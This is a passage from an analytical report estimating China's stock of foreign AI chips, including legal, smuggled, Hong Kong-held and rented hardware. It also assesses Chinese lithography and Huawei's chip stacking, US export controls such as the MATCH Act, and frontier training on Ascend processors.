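| A800 | 121,000 | 38,000 | ChinaTalk |
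| H800 | 116,000 | 116,000 | ChinaTalk |
| H20 | 1.5 million | 224,000 | ChinaTalk |
| AMD chips | 36,000 | 22,000 | ChinaTalk |
| All of the above | 2 million | 460,000 | ChinaTalk; 395,000–570,000 |
| Licensed H200s on the mainland | About 50,000 | 50,000 | Rough estimate from press reports; 20,000–80,000 |
| Smuggled chips through 2025, mostly H100s, H200s, B200s and B300s | 466,000 | 663,000 | Epoch AI; 294,000–1.6 million |

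H20s make up three-quarters of the legal chips but provide only about half of their compute. ChinaTalk argues that the H20's memory makes it better than an H100 at running models. During a pause, Chinese companies could use the H20s to serve their customers and keep faster chips for training.

### How many chips did smugglers bring in?

Gregory Allen told the US House science committee in written testimony that large-scale smuggling of H100s was underway by early 2024. Reporters at The Information interviewed participants in eight smuggling networks, each of which showed evidence of deals worth more than $100 million. When one group learned of an upcoming inspection, it copied the serial numbers of servers already in China onto other servers.

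Epoch AI estimates the amount of smuggled compute in two ways. The first starts with alleged smuggling described in indictments and news reports, which totals about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases account for nearly 90% of this compute. In one, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of hardware. In the other, the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia could find only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI discounts the alleged amounts because some allegations may be false or exaggerated, then scales up the total because most smuggling probably goes unnoticed. This gives a median estimate of 530,000 H100-equivalents.

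The second method starts with the black market inside China, where reporters found dozens of sellers. Epoch AI multiplies the number of sellers by the volume each might handle, adds an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports, and gets about 700,000. Blending the two results gives the 663,000 in the table.

Estimates of how much hardware has been smuggled into China depend mainly on the share of smuggling that is detected. Epoch AI assumes about 25%, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, and allows anything from 10% to 80%. Known cases would make up most of the total at 80% detection, but only a tenth of it at 10%. The low end of Epoch AI's range for total smuggling is much better supported than the high end, because the public allegations alone nearly reach it.

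Trade records provide some independent support. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. At the price per unit of compute in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents. Some of that hardware may already be counted in the known cases, so the two figures shouldn't be added together.

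ChinaTalk's estimate of 452,000 H100-equivalents is lower mainly because it assumes fewer of the chips smuggled in 2025 were from the newer Blackwell generation. (A Blackwell B200 counts as about 2.5 H100s.) These models are also sensitive to new information. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 when the Supermicro case became public.

There doesn't seem to be a published estimate of smuggling for 2026. Investigators disrupted several large operations, which should have reduced the flow but didn't stop it. Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole* reports that Nvidia B300s were found in a data center that China Telecom uses. By the end of October, sellers on the mainland were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for an eight-chip H200 server, three times the price a year earlier, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds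 import approval*. That suggests supply fell well short of demand, though we can't infer the size of either from the price. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China* describes research that found numerical traces of Blackwell training in the published weights of Chinese models. But the companies could have rented the Blackwells abroad, so the traces don't show that the chips were in China.

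A reasonable central assumption is that smugglers brought in half as much compute in 2026 as in 2025, or 240,000 H100-equivalents.

### The H200s in Hong Kong

The US and Chinese governments both restrict China's imports of the H200, which has the same peak arithmetic speed as the H100 but more memory. President Trump announced in December 2025 that he would allow sales, and the US export-control agency began considering applications case by case in January (BIS, *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026)). Under the conditions listed in Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), Nvidia could ship China at most half as many chips as it shipped to American customers for domestic use, and an independent US laboratory had to test the chips going to China. By May, the US government had cleared about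 ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 H200s each, but The Next Web's *US clears H200 sales to 10 Chinese firms* reported that no chips had arrived because the Chinese government had told the buyers to wait.

The first sizable deliveries of Nvidia H200s came in August, when ByteDance and Tencent received roughly 10,000 each. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China* reports that China's National Development and Reform Commission must approve every purchase and wants companies to keep most of their allowance off the mainland. CNA's sources said in November that several large internet companies had about 10,000 each. CNA also cites a report that Beijing's approvals might total fewer than 200,000.

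On November 17, Nvidia's interim chief executive said the company had stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H200, to China after selling $2.4 billion of them there in the quarter ending in October. The Standard's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* notes that she gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. If an eight-chip H200 server cost about $300,000 before its price tripled, $2.4 billion would buy 64,000 chips at the earlier price, or somewhat more if Nvidia sold the chips without the rest of the server. This fits the reports of several 10,000-chip deliveries, though buyers may have spent some of the money on other Hopper products.

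A far larger number, about 600,000 H200s, are in Hong Kong waiting for Beijing's approval, according to two anonymous sources cited by CNA. That is more compute than all of China's legal purchases through 2025. The figure is a bit hard to reconcile with AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026), which reports that Kessler, the US export-control official, told Congress in July that exports of H200s to China had been "minimal". US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so either most of the chips arrived after July or Kessler didn't count them.

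Nvidia's revenue suggests that Chinese companies have not yet paid for most of these chips. At the same price per chip, 600,000 H200s would cost more than $20 billion. Nvidia or its distributors could perhaps still ship them somewhere else. Members planning a pause would want that to happen first, because once a pause was coming, Beijing could reverse its own import policy and move the chips across the border within days. It would have to move them because Hong Kong has too little data center capacity to run them all. Tom's Hardware calculates that 500,000 H200s would need about 625 megawatts, while all of Hong Kong's data centers have 581 megawatts.

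Weaker chips could also add substantially to China's computing power. CNA reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which comply with the export rules. If each did a quarter of an H100's arithmetic, which is only a guess, the orders would add more than 750,000 H100-equivalents. The totals below exclude these cards because they might not all be delivered, but members would need to watch them.

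### Chips that Chinese companies rent abroad

ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies can use about 1.03 million H100-equivalents in foreign data centers, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. It adds up known projects, the largest of which is a ByteDance cluster with Oracle in Johor, Malaysia, and multiplies the total to account for undiscovered ones. ChinaTalk calls this the most uncertain part of its count.

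Subtracting the rented chips reduces ChinaTalk's total for China from 2.8 million H100-equivalents to about 1.8 million, half of which is Chinese-made hardware. A companion ChinaTalk article reached the same 2.8 million total by estimating how much compute China's AI companies need. This gives some support to the total but not to the subtraction, because a workload can run either in China or on rented chips elsewhere. A Chinese government speech, linked in a reader's comment under the first article, offers a possible check on the 1.8 million. It put the country's AI compute at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. If officials were counting 16-bit arithmetic, that equals about 1.6 million H100s.

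Many of the chips that Chinese developers rent abroad are newer than anything China can legally import, so losing them would hurt more than their number suggests. The rented chips also seem useful for large-scale training, although ChinaTalk doubts this because of the delay in communicating with China. A training run needs fast communication between its own chips, but their distance from China hardly matters. Patel and colleagues report that ByteDance trained its Seed models in an American cloud.

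The United States has already begun restricting this access. A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 requires a license for covered chips in any data center that gives Chinese-headquartered companies more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) equates that to about 750 H100s. The threshold applies to each data center or group of linked data centers, so renting a million H100-equivalents without exceeding it would take more than 1,300 separate sites. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the rule can also cover chips that are already installed. Operators that already serve Chinese customers have 90 days to get a license or face restrictions on future exports. This gives operators that want more Nvidia chips a strong incentive to comply,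 but it doesn't switch off the chips they have, so cutting off access during a pause would still depend on the host governments.

### Failed chips and old chips

Estimates of how long AI chips last often mix failure, when a chip stops working, with obsolescence, when a chip still works about as well as it did when new but its owner can buy something better. A pause would affect the two very differently.

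Meta's training of Llama 3 is a useful guide to how often chips fail. Meta reported in 2024 that a run on 16,384 H100s had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about half of them from faulty GPUs or their memory. If each of these faults had destroyed a different chip, Meta would have been losing about 9% of its chips a year. The true loss is probably lower, since some faults disappear after a restart and technicians can repair others.

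Repairs matter a lot because Nvidia's servers typically hold eight chips. If 9% of chips fail each year, about 53% of servers would contain at least one dead chip within a year. Technicians could keep about 91% of the servers full by moving working chips between them, and could take fans, boards and power supplies from the dismantled ones. ChinaTalk points out that Nvidia would not service large clusters of smuggled chips, and that nobody knows how well other engineers can service them. A permanent loss of 5% a year seems a fair central guess, with 2% and 9% as the extremes.

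Companies usually stop training on chips long before they break, mainly because new chips are much faster. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, finds that older generations have been used to train frontier models for roughly four years. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming et al., 2026) found that 16-bit performance doubles every 1.43 years, which makes a new chip about seven times as fast as a four-year-old one. Power consumption grows much more slowly, so an old chip does far less work with the same electricity.

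During a pause, China could not import the faster replacements. It could replace an old H100 only with a 950DT, at half the arithmetic speed, or a 960DT, at about the same speed. Chinese companies would have little reason to retire a working H100 unless they ran short of electricity. At a 5% annual failure rate, 81% of the foreign chips China held at the end of 2026 would still be running at the end of 2030, and at 9%, 69% would be. If members applied the four-year figure to China, they would expect nearly all of those chips to be out of use by then.

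### The total

The next table combines these estimates for the end of 2026, in H100-equivalents. It excludes rented chips and any foreign components inside Ascend chips. The losses use annual failure rates of 9%, 5% and 2%. The average chip in the central case is about two years old.

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases through 2025 | 395,000 | 460,000 | 570,000 |
| Smuggled through 2025 | 290,000 | 660,000 | 1,600,000 |
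| Smuggled in 2026 (assumed) | 0 | 240,000 | 480,000 |
| H200s on the mainland | 20,000 | 50,000 | 80,000 |
| H200s in Hong Kong | 0 | 0 | 600,000 |
| Failed chips | −140,000 | −130,000 | −90,000 |
| **Unlocked foreign compute** | **about 560,000** | **about 1.3 million** | **about 3.2 million** |

The low and high columns assume every estimate is wrong in the same direction, so the true figure is very likely between them. The Hong Kong chips are the exception, because Beijing could add them regardless of the other figures. Adding them would raise the central figure from 1.3 million to 1.9 million.

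Without further imports, failures would reduce the central estimate of 1.3 million to a little over 1 million by the end of 2030. The low estimate would fall to about 390,000 and the high one to 3 million.

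## What could raise or lower Chinese production by 2030?

China's stock of foreign chips can hardly grow during a pause, so its compute in 2030 will depend mostly on its own factories. Chinese EUV machines and Huawei's stacked logic could eventually lead to better chips, but both will probably arrive too late to add much compute before 2031. Export controls could affect production sooner, because the factories run on foreign machines that need foreign parts and regular servicing.

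### A Chinese EUV machine

An EUV machine makes its light by firing lasers at droplets of molten tin thousands of times a second, as TecnoAndroid's *In Cina arriva un’innovazione per la produzione dei chip AI* explains. Each hit turns the tin into a plasma hot enough to emit EUV light. Air and glass absorb this light, so the machine works in a vacuum and steers the light with mirrors. Even very good mirrors reflect only about 70% of it, which leaves less than 3% after ten mirrors. A commercial machine therefore needs an extremely bright source and nearly perfect mirrors, and it must be reliable enough to expose wafers day and night.

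China has a prototype machine that can generate extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, according to a Reuters investigation summarized in Jacobs's *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine*. A team that includes former ASML engineers finished it in early 2025 in a secret laboratory in Shenzhen. The machine fills most of a factory floor and had not produced a working chip when Reuters reported on it that December. The team built it partly from old ASML components and parts of used Nikon and Canon machines, some bought at auction. Salvaged parts may be good enough for one prototype, but they won't supply a production line. A Chinese optics institute has fed EUV light into a working optical system, but its accuracy is still well behind that of Carl Zeiss, the German company that makes ASML's mirrors.

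In October 2026, Richard Yu, who runs Huawei's consumer business, confirmed that China was developing its own EUV equipment but gave no date, according to the Russian report *Китай разрабатывает передовой EUV-литограф* (2026). The same month, the Shanghai startup Langdao Silex showed a prototype light source and said that 90% of its components were Chinese. Jo (2026), in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, found that the prototype's reported performance was far below what a commercial machine needs. Ahn Jin-ho, a Korean EUV specialist Jo interviewed, suspects that such announcements are partly meant to persuade the United States that its controls are futile. He recalls that a Chinese 193-nanometer machine caused excitement a few years ago, but he has yet to hear of anyone using it in mass production.

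The published dates for Chinese EUV refer to different milestones:

| Who gives the date | Date | Milestone |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese government, via Jacobs | 2028 | Working chips from the prototype |
| People close to the project, via Jacobs | 2030 | Working chips from the prototype |
| Langdao Silex, via Jo | 2029–2031 | A commercial light source |
| Epoch AI | Probably after 2030 | Domestic advanced lithography machines |
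| Experts interviewed by Jo | Probably not before 2036 | A viable EUV machine |

Even if China met the government's date, the machine would have very little time to affect production by 2030. After the first working chip, engineers would have to make the machine reliable and build many copies, while SMIC developed a manufacturing process around it. Chipmakers began using EUV in volume around 2019, about 13 years after ASML delivered its first demonstration machines. China can learn from ASML's solutions, but if it took half as long after the Shenzhen prototype, it would reach volume production in mid-2031. An Ascend takes about eight months to make, so a wafer would have to enter production by about April 2030 to become a processor that year.

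### Domestic DUV machines and other tools

Chinese DUV machines are much closer to use. In July 2026, Reuters reported that state-owned Shanghai Aishengna had begun "mass producing" immersion DUV machines, which put a layer of water between the lens and the wafer to print finer patterns (*China starts production of home-grown immersion deep-ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says*, The Straits Times). The company planned to produce about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, for customers including SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT. Reuters' source expected the machines to need further testing and considered them far from matching ASML's. This sounds more like a trial at customers' factories than mass production.

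There is some reason to doubt the schedule too. Aishengna absorbed staff from Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), China's best-known lithography company. An anonymous industry expert in The Insider's *Китай впервые начал серийное производство отечественных DUV-литографов, поставку которых запрещают США* says that SMEE has been promising a machine for 28 nm chips "in half a year" for about ten years. He says the most advanced machine it has put into series production is for 90 nm chips. Aishengna also took in a team from Yuliangsheng, an affiliate of Huawei's toolmaker SiCarrier. The expert thinks Huawei's own projects are going better, though they are far more secret.

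According to Ma, SMEE claims that its machines have helped process more than 10 million wafers on leading Chinese production lines and are available over 92% of the time. But the claim concerns dry machines, which can't print the finest layers of a 7 nm-class chip. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* found no confirmed use of SMEE's immersion machine in production as of April 2026.

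Aishengna's 25 machines could matter a great deal to a government that puts AI first, but only if they can align one mask with the next to within a few nanometers. Without that precision, even a hundred of them wouldn't help. The 25 would add little to China's total, since Chinese factories have at least 340 DUV machines, by an estimate in Hindustan Times' *Not all America’s new chip curbs on China are well-advised*, but AI chips need only a small part of that fleet. If a good machine makes 180 exposures an hour around the clock, and an advanced wafer needs 50 of them, one machine could handle about 2,600 wafers a month. Eight could handle the 20,000 at the low end of estimates for SMIC's advanced output. At a quarter of a good machine's speed, Aishengna's 25 could handle about 16,000.

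Other Chinese tools are further along. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* describes Chinese etching and deposition machines (which remove and add thin layers of material) as at or near the level advanced chips require, though perhaps slower and not yet available in large enough numbers. Bernstein, a research firm, estimates that local suppliers' share of chipmaking-tool sales in China rose from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026, according to Hindustan Times. If the share kept rising at about three percentage points a year, it would be near 40% in 2030. Chinese factories would still buy most of their equipment from abroad, and because the share covers all tools, it doesn't measure progress in lithography.

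Materials are another gap. James (2026) points out in *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV* that Chinese suppliers hold less than 1% of the market for the photoresist, or light-sensitive coating, that immersion machines need. Japanese companies make most of the rest. Every exposure uses up photoresist, and it typically spoils within about a year, so China could not stockpile it for a long pause the way it can stockpile machines.

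### Stacking two layers of logic

Huawei's LogicFolding splits a processor's circuits between two dies and joins them face to face. Ordinary stacks such as HBM connect their layers with solder bumps, which are too large and too far apart to connect two halves of a fast circuit. Huawei instead uses hybrid bonding, which joins copper pads on one die directly to copper pads on the other. A signal that would have crossed the chip on a long wire can then take a short vertical path. Shorter wires can make the chip faster, and they use less energy to carry signals.

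The first folded chip, the Kirin 9050 Pro, went on sale in Huawei phones in September 2026. According to Huawei's figures, reported in Global Times' *Huawei launches high-performance Kirin 9050 Pro chip*, density rose from about 155 million to 238 million transistors per square millimeter. At equal performance, power consumption fell by 66% in the part that runs AI models, 58% in graphics and 41% in the main processor cores. Huawei also reported a 13% gain in peak clock speed, according to Epoch AI.

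The review channel Geekerwan had a lab cut the chip open, and the cross-section confirmed that it is a stack of two dies bonded copper to copper, according to Tom's Hardware's *Qualcomm will license patents behind Huawei’s LogicFolding chip architecture, report says*. The upper die holds the circuits that do the calculations, and the lower one is mostly cache (fast memory for data in use) and input/output. This is easier than stacking two layers of heavily used logic, because cache gives off much less heat.

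Huawei calculates its reported gains by counting the transistors in both layers but the area of only one. Die photographs described in IT之家's *华为首款“韬定律逻辑折叠”芯片海思麒麟 9050 Pro 裸片显微照首曝* show two dies of about 121 mm² each, compared with one of 122 mm² in an earlier chip. Huawei therefore used about twice as much silicon to hold roughly 50% more transistors. Folding fits more circuitry into a package without getting more out of each wafer, so it would not relieve a shortage of wafers at SMIC.

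Some of the power savings also come from having more circuits. Tom's Hardware reports that the AI part of the chip keeps the same speed at a 63% lower clock frequency, so it must perform about 2.7 times as many operations per clock cycle. Running more circuits slowly at a lower voltage saves power on a flat chip too. In a phone test in *Kirin возвращается в большую игру* (2026), a Russian article, the new model ran for 9 hours 56 minutes, 21% longer than its predecessor. Its battery was 13% larger, so other changes account for only about 6%. The screen and radio use much of a phone's power, so the chip may have improved by more than that.

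Large AI dies are harder to stack because a smaller share of them work. If a factory bonds dies without first removing the defective ones, a stack works only if both of its dies do. The table uses Epoch AI's assumed defect density, adds the Ascend 950's 400 mm² dies, and excludes bonding failures.

| Area of each die | Single dies that work | Working stacks from 100 pairs, untested | Working stacks from 200 dies, if tested first |
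|---|---|---|---|
| 137 mm² (phone) | 70% | 49 | 70 |
| 400 mm² (Ascend 950) | 35% | 12 | 35 |
| 800 mm² (largest practical) | 12% | About 1 | 12 |

Testing dies before bonding them would recover most of the loss, but LogicFolding depends mainly on machines that bond whole wafers, which rules out sorting good dies from bad ones. When a circuit is split between two dies, each half is also difficult to test alone. Huawei uses the Kirin 9050 Pro only in its most expensive phones, which may mean that yields are low even for small dies.

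Heat is also a bigger problem for larger chips. A phone chip uses about 10 watts, or roughly 8 watts per square centimeter of footprint. An AI processor uses hundreds of watts. A stack using 600 watts over 8 square centimeters would have to shed about nine times as much heat per square centimeter as the phone chip, and heat from one die would have to pass through the other.

Huawei has access to most of the tools. Epoch AI finds that US controls don't explicitly cover wafer bonders, aligners or the machines that polish the surfaces before bonding. They do cover some of the tools for making connections through a die, which Huawei will need more of if it stacks more than two layers. China also has experience in packaging, and its flash-memory maker YMTC already uses hybrid bonding, though on chips that run cooler and tolerate defects better.

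The Ascend 990, the first Ascend to use LogicFolding, is due in 2030. Huawei plans to develop the technique on phone chips until then. A folded processor needs at least as much silicon as a flat one to do the same arithmetic, and new Ascends usually take several quarters to reach volume production, so LogicFolding should add almost nothing to China's total compute by the end of 2030. It could have a much larger effect on the speed and electricity use of Chinese chips in the 2030s.

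### The controls in late 2026

The Netherlands has blocked sales of EUV machines to China since 2019 and extended its controls to the best DUV machines in 2023. Chinese companies can still buy many older DUV models. According to ChinaTalk, the American toolmakers KLA, Lam Research and Applied Materials are barred from servicing machines in advanced Chinese factories, but ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron are still allowed to.

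Controls on tools for making HBM have similar gaps. According to Epoch AI's list, they cover the machines that fill the vertical connections with copper. They also cover Lam's machines for etching the holes those connections run through, but not Tokyo Electron's. They place few limits on tools for thinning wafers and none on tools for bonding or inspecting the stacks. CXMT can therefore still buy much of what it needs to stack memory.

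The MATCH Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in April 2026, would close many of these gaps. According to Tom's Hardware, its two main provisions would ban sales of immersion DUV machines to anyone in China and have the government deny licenses by default for equipment, spare parts and servicing at any factory run by SMIC, CXMT, YMTC, Hua Hong or Huawei. A committee amendment removed a countrywide ban on cryogenic etching machines, which etch at very low temperatures.

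The bill would give allied governments 150 days to adopt equivalent controls. If they refused, the United States would apply its own rules to foreign machines that contain American technology, as practically all do. The Senate version allows up to 90 more days (Zhang, 2026, *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools*). If the president signed the bill at the end of December 2026, allies would have until around the end of May 2027, or late August with the full extension.

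None of this was law in early December 2026. A scandal at Nvidia had given the bill new momentum, and Congress was about to decide whether to attach it to the annual defense bill, which almost always passes. The Dutch foreign minister said during a visit to Beijing in late November that his government was trying to stop the proposal, and the European Commission also wants Congress to drop it.

### What would happen if servicing stopped?

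ASML and Tokyo Electron keep full-time staff at Chinese factories to calibrate machines and replace worn parts. ChinaTalk reports that some experts expect the tools to stop working within a year without this help. Bernstein's analysts think the MATCH bill would make maintenance almost impossible and could freeze China's advanced chipmaking at its present level, according to Liberal.gr's *Η Νομοθεσία MATCH μπλοκάρει τις φιλοδοξίες της Κίνας στους ημιαγωγούς*.

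Output would probably change little in the first weeks. Factories have spare parts, and most of the service engineers are Chinese citizens hired locally, so SMIC could recruit them by offering higher salaries. Over the following months, machines would drift out of calibration. AI chip production would be affected early because multi-patterning needs very precise alignment. If defects rose by half, SMIC would get 40% fewer working AI processors from the same number of wafers.

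Later, the machines would start to break down. The lasers in DUV machines wear out, for example, and replacements usually come from ASML's subsidiary Cymer or from Gigaphoton in Japan. According to ChinaTalk, the bill is vague about whether these companies could keep supplying them. Beijing RSLaser might provide a substitute, and unauthorized copies of many other parts are easy to find. When parts ran out, factories would strip some machines to repair others. If 5% of the remaining machines stopped each month, 54% would be running after a year. Combined with the lower yield, this would reduce AI processor output to about a third.

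The Chinese government could avoid much of that loss by making fewer chips of other kinds. Under the earlier assumptions about exposures, even 125,000 advanced wafers a month would occupy fewer than 50 good machines. Not all of China's 340 are suitable, but the government could move some from lines that make chips for phones and cars and use others for parts. SMIC's experience with American tools also suggests that production can continue without service. American companies have not serviced its advanced lines since the October 2022 controls, and production there has grown. But lithography machines are harder to maintain than those tools, and China has fewer domestic alternatives to them.

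A ban on new machines might reduce 2030 production more than a loss of servicing would, because the high forecasts depend on a huge expansion of memory factories. Epoch AI's optimistic case for 2030, 12–18 million H100-equivalents from Huawei, requires 600,000 HBM wafers a month. If CXMT stayed at its present 300,000 wafers a month and used 30% of them for HBM, that would be enough for about 2–3 million H100-equivalents by the same arithmetic. Using all of CXMT's wafers would raise this to 6–9 million, but China would then need another source of memory for its phones and computers. CXMT could still expand somewhat with machines it has already bought.

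If the members of a pause cut off servicing years in advance, China will have time to train engineers and copy parts. But if they wait until the pause begins, the cutoff will take some months to reduce output.

### Do controls slow China down or speed it up?

The evidence that controls have slowed China is quite strong. Without EUV machines, SMIC achieves only about half of TSMC's transistor density. Industry insiders put the yield of its advanced chips at about 40%, compared with the usual 80%, according to Hindustan Times, and a Bernstein analyst says that Chinese chipmakers cannot shrink their circuits further with the machines they have. The report gives no die size for the 40% yield, but if it refers to the Ascend 950's dies, it is close to the 35% that Epoch AI's assumptions imply. Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China’s Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* (2026)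 reports that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations supports the MATCH Act because, he says, China has worked hard to exploit the gaps in existing rules.

Opponents argue that tighter controls give Chinese factories a reason to buy Chinese tools. ASML's chief financial officer, Roger Dassen, expects the MATCH Act to speed up China's development of competing machines. Hindustan Times adds that ASML's sales to China, which made up 19% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, pay for research. It also cites the pseudonymous lithography specialist Lithos Graphein, who thinks Aishengna would probably end up with the machines ASML could no longer service, and could hire ASML's local staff and take the machines apart.

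The rise in local toolmakers' market share supports this argument, but it doesn't show how much of the rise the controls caused. China was subsidizing domestic tools long before 2022, and a Chinese commentator quoted by Ma says that domestic substitution will continue whether the United States tightens or relaxes its controls. If he is right, selling China more machines would not delay this substitution much. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China and sponsors the bill, similarly believes that Beijing will use ASML's machines to build its own industry and then push ASML out of the market.

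Both sides could be right, because a ban on chipmaking machines could reduce China's output for several years but make its toolmakers stronger in the 2030s. A pause that ended by 2030 would then benefit from the lower output and mostly avoid the stronger toolmakers, while a ten-year pause would last long enough to be affected by them.

Slow and incomplete controls look like the worst option. Chinese companies' share of ASML's equipment sales rose from about 15% in 2022 to 40% in 2024, as they bought machines that were still legal to sell to them. The number of DUV machines in Chinese factories has more than doubled since the end of 2023. The MATCH Act's grace period of up to eight months would give Chinese companies another chance to stock up on machines and parts.

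### How China could retaliate

If the MATCH Act passes, observers expect China to further restrict exports of critical raw materials, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). China restricted exports of gallium and germanium in 2023 and of several rare earths in 2025. Under Chinese decrees adopted in 2026, foreign companies also risk heavy penalties if they break contracts to comply with another country's sanctions. China could therefore punish a toolmaker that stopped servicing SMIC because of American law. ASML has up to $9 billion in annual Chinese sales at stake, much more than the $1–1.5 billion it earns there from servicing.

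China may have even more leverage through ordinary chips. It makes about two-thirds of the world's 28 nm chips, which go into cars and consumer electronics. If it stopped exporting them, foreign manufacturers could run short within months, perhaps before SMIC's machines began to fail.

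## Can frontier models be trained on Chinese chips?

Chinese companies have trained large language models on Ascend processors from start to finish. But their best-documented runs used about 8,000 of them, and a frontier model would need far more. How well such a run would go depends on memory, networking, reliability and software as well as peak speed.

### Reading text and writing text

Pretraining is the first stage of training and usually the longest. The model reads trillions of tokens of existing text and learns to predict each one from those before it. Because the text already exists, a chip can process thousands of tokens at once. It fetches each parameter (a number the model has learned) from memory and uses it for all the tokens. At 16-bit precision, a parameter takes two bytes, and applying it to one token takes two operations, so a batch of 4,000 tokens requires 4,000 operations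 per byte fetched. An Ascend 910C can do about 240 operations in the time it takes to read a byte. Arithmetic speed is therefore the bottleneck, and faster memory would help little.

In reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, the model writes its own answers to problems such as programming tasks. A program scores them, and training makes the better answers more likely. As in decode, the chip must read the parameters again for every token it writes. If it writes 64 answers at once, it does 64 operations per byte, and the 910C's arithmetic units sit idle about three-quarters of the time. Huawei's engineers saw the same pattern when they simulated about 10,000 model designs for *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025). Arithmetic usually limited training, while memory access limited inference (running a finished model).

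Most large models now use a mixture-of-experts (MoE) design, which makes this less clear. An MoE model sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, or experts. If it uses 8 of 256 experts per token, a batch of 4,000 tokens gives each expert only 125 on average, too few to use a 910C fully. Engineers can pool tokens from many chips so that each expert gets more, but the chips then have to exchange data constantly.

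Reinforcement learning can involve generating a lot of text. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes how DeepSeek trained separate specialist models for fields such as mathematics and coding, each with its own reinforcement learning. DeepSeek then trained a single model by having it write answers and learn from how the specialists would have continued them.

The chips that write the answers can be different from the ones that update the model. *TeleChat to Xing4* (2026) describes how China Telecom, a state-owned operator, runs the two jobs on separate groups of Ascends and carries unfinished answers over from one version of the model to the next. During a pause, H20s and other chips with good memory bandwidth could therefore write the answers. China Telecom also uses a small model to guess several tokens ahead, and the large model checks the guesses in one pass. This gets more arithmetic out of each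 memory read and made writing 2.7 to 3.8 times as fast.

Huawei's 950DT seems to be quite good at generating tokens for reinforcement learning. The Chinese AI company MiniMax claims that its M4 model generates 1,589 tokens per second on each 950DT, according to Global Times' *MiniMax unveils AI model for Chinese chips*. That matched the speed of smaller models on Nvidia's GB300, which has twice the memory bandwidth and more than seven times the peak 4-bit speed. At that rate, ten thousand 950DTs would generate about 1.4 trillion tokens a day. The figures come from MiniMax and compare different models, so they are weak evidence that the two chips perform equally well. But they fit the idea that H100-equivalents understate the value of chips with plenty of memory bandwidth for reinforcement learning.

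### Could chips without HBM do the pretraining?

If pretraining depends mainly on arithmetic, China might not need HBM for it. Some people argue that China could build processors with ordinary memory and pretrain on those, at several times the cost. Huawei's 950PR, which is already in production, could be used to test this. It probably has no HBM, and it has half the 910C's bandwidth.

The argument works for multiplying large matrices, which is most of the arithmetic in a language model. But a training step also includes many small operations that add numbers, rescale them or convert them between formats, and these do very little arithmetic on each byte. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), a technical report from the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute, breaks down one training step of DeepSeek-V4-Pro on 910Cs. Operations on the chips' vector units, which handle most of the small operations, took 36.5% of the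 computing time, and the units spent most of that time moving data.

If the memory were half as fast, these operations would take up to twice as long, adding about 37% to the computing time. Some of the matrix multiplications were also limited by memory speed, so the slowdown could be larger. In the worst case, every operation would take twice as long, doubling the computing time.

A chip without HBM would therefore cost perhaps 1.4 to 2 times as much per unit of pretraining, if it cost the same to make. That penalty is smaller than the one assumed in the argument, but the estimate comes from one model on one type of chip. It also leaves out reinforcement learning, for which China would still need chips with HBM or many more slow ones. The 950PRs belong in a count of China's pretraining compute, at a discount, although no company seems to have announced a large pretraining run on them.

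### The runs so far

The best-documented run is Huawei's own. *Pangu Ultra* (2025) describes a model with 135 billion parameters that Huawei trained on 13.2 trillion tokens using 8,192 Ascends. It is a dense model, meaning that every token passes through all of the parameters. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, two to make the prediction and four to work out how to improve it, so the total was

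6 × (135 × 10<sup>9</sup>) × (13.2 × 10<sup>12</sup>) ≈ 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP

This slightly exceeds the EU's threshold for high-impact models. If the processors were 910Bs, as their 64 GB of memory suggests, pretraining took about two and a half months. Huawei says it also did the reinforcement learning on Ascends.

Huawei's engineers reached 52% utilization partly by fixing a scheduling problem. They had divided the model into eight stages on different chips, like an assembly line, so the later stages had to wait for the first batch to reach them. With 16 small batches in each training step, the chips sat idle for 7/(7 + 16), or 30%, of the time. Splitting each chip's share of the model into six smaller pieces and interleaving them cut this to 7/(7 + 96), or about 7%. That brought utilization to 43%, and combining small operations and overlapping communication with arithmetic raised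 it to 52%.

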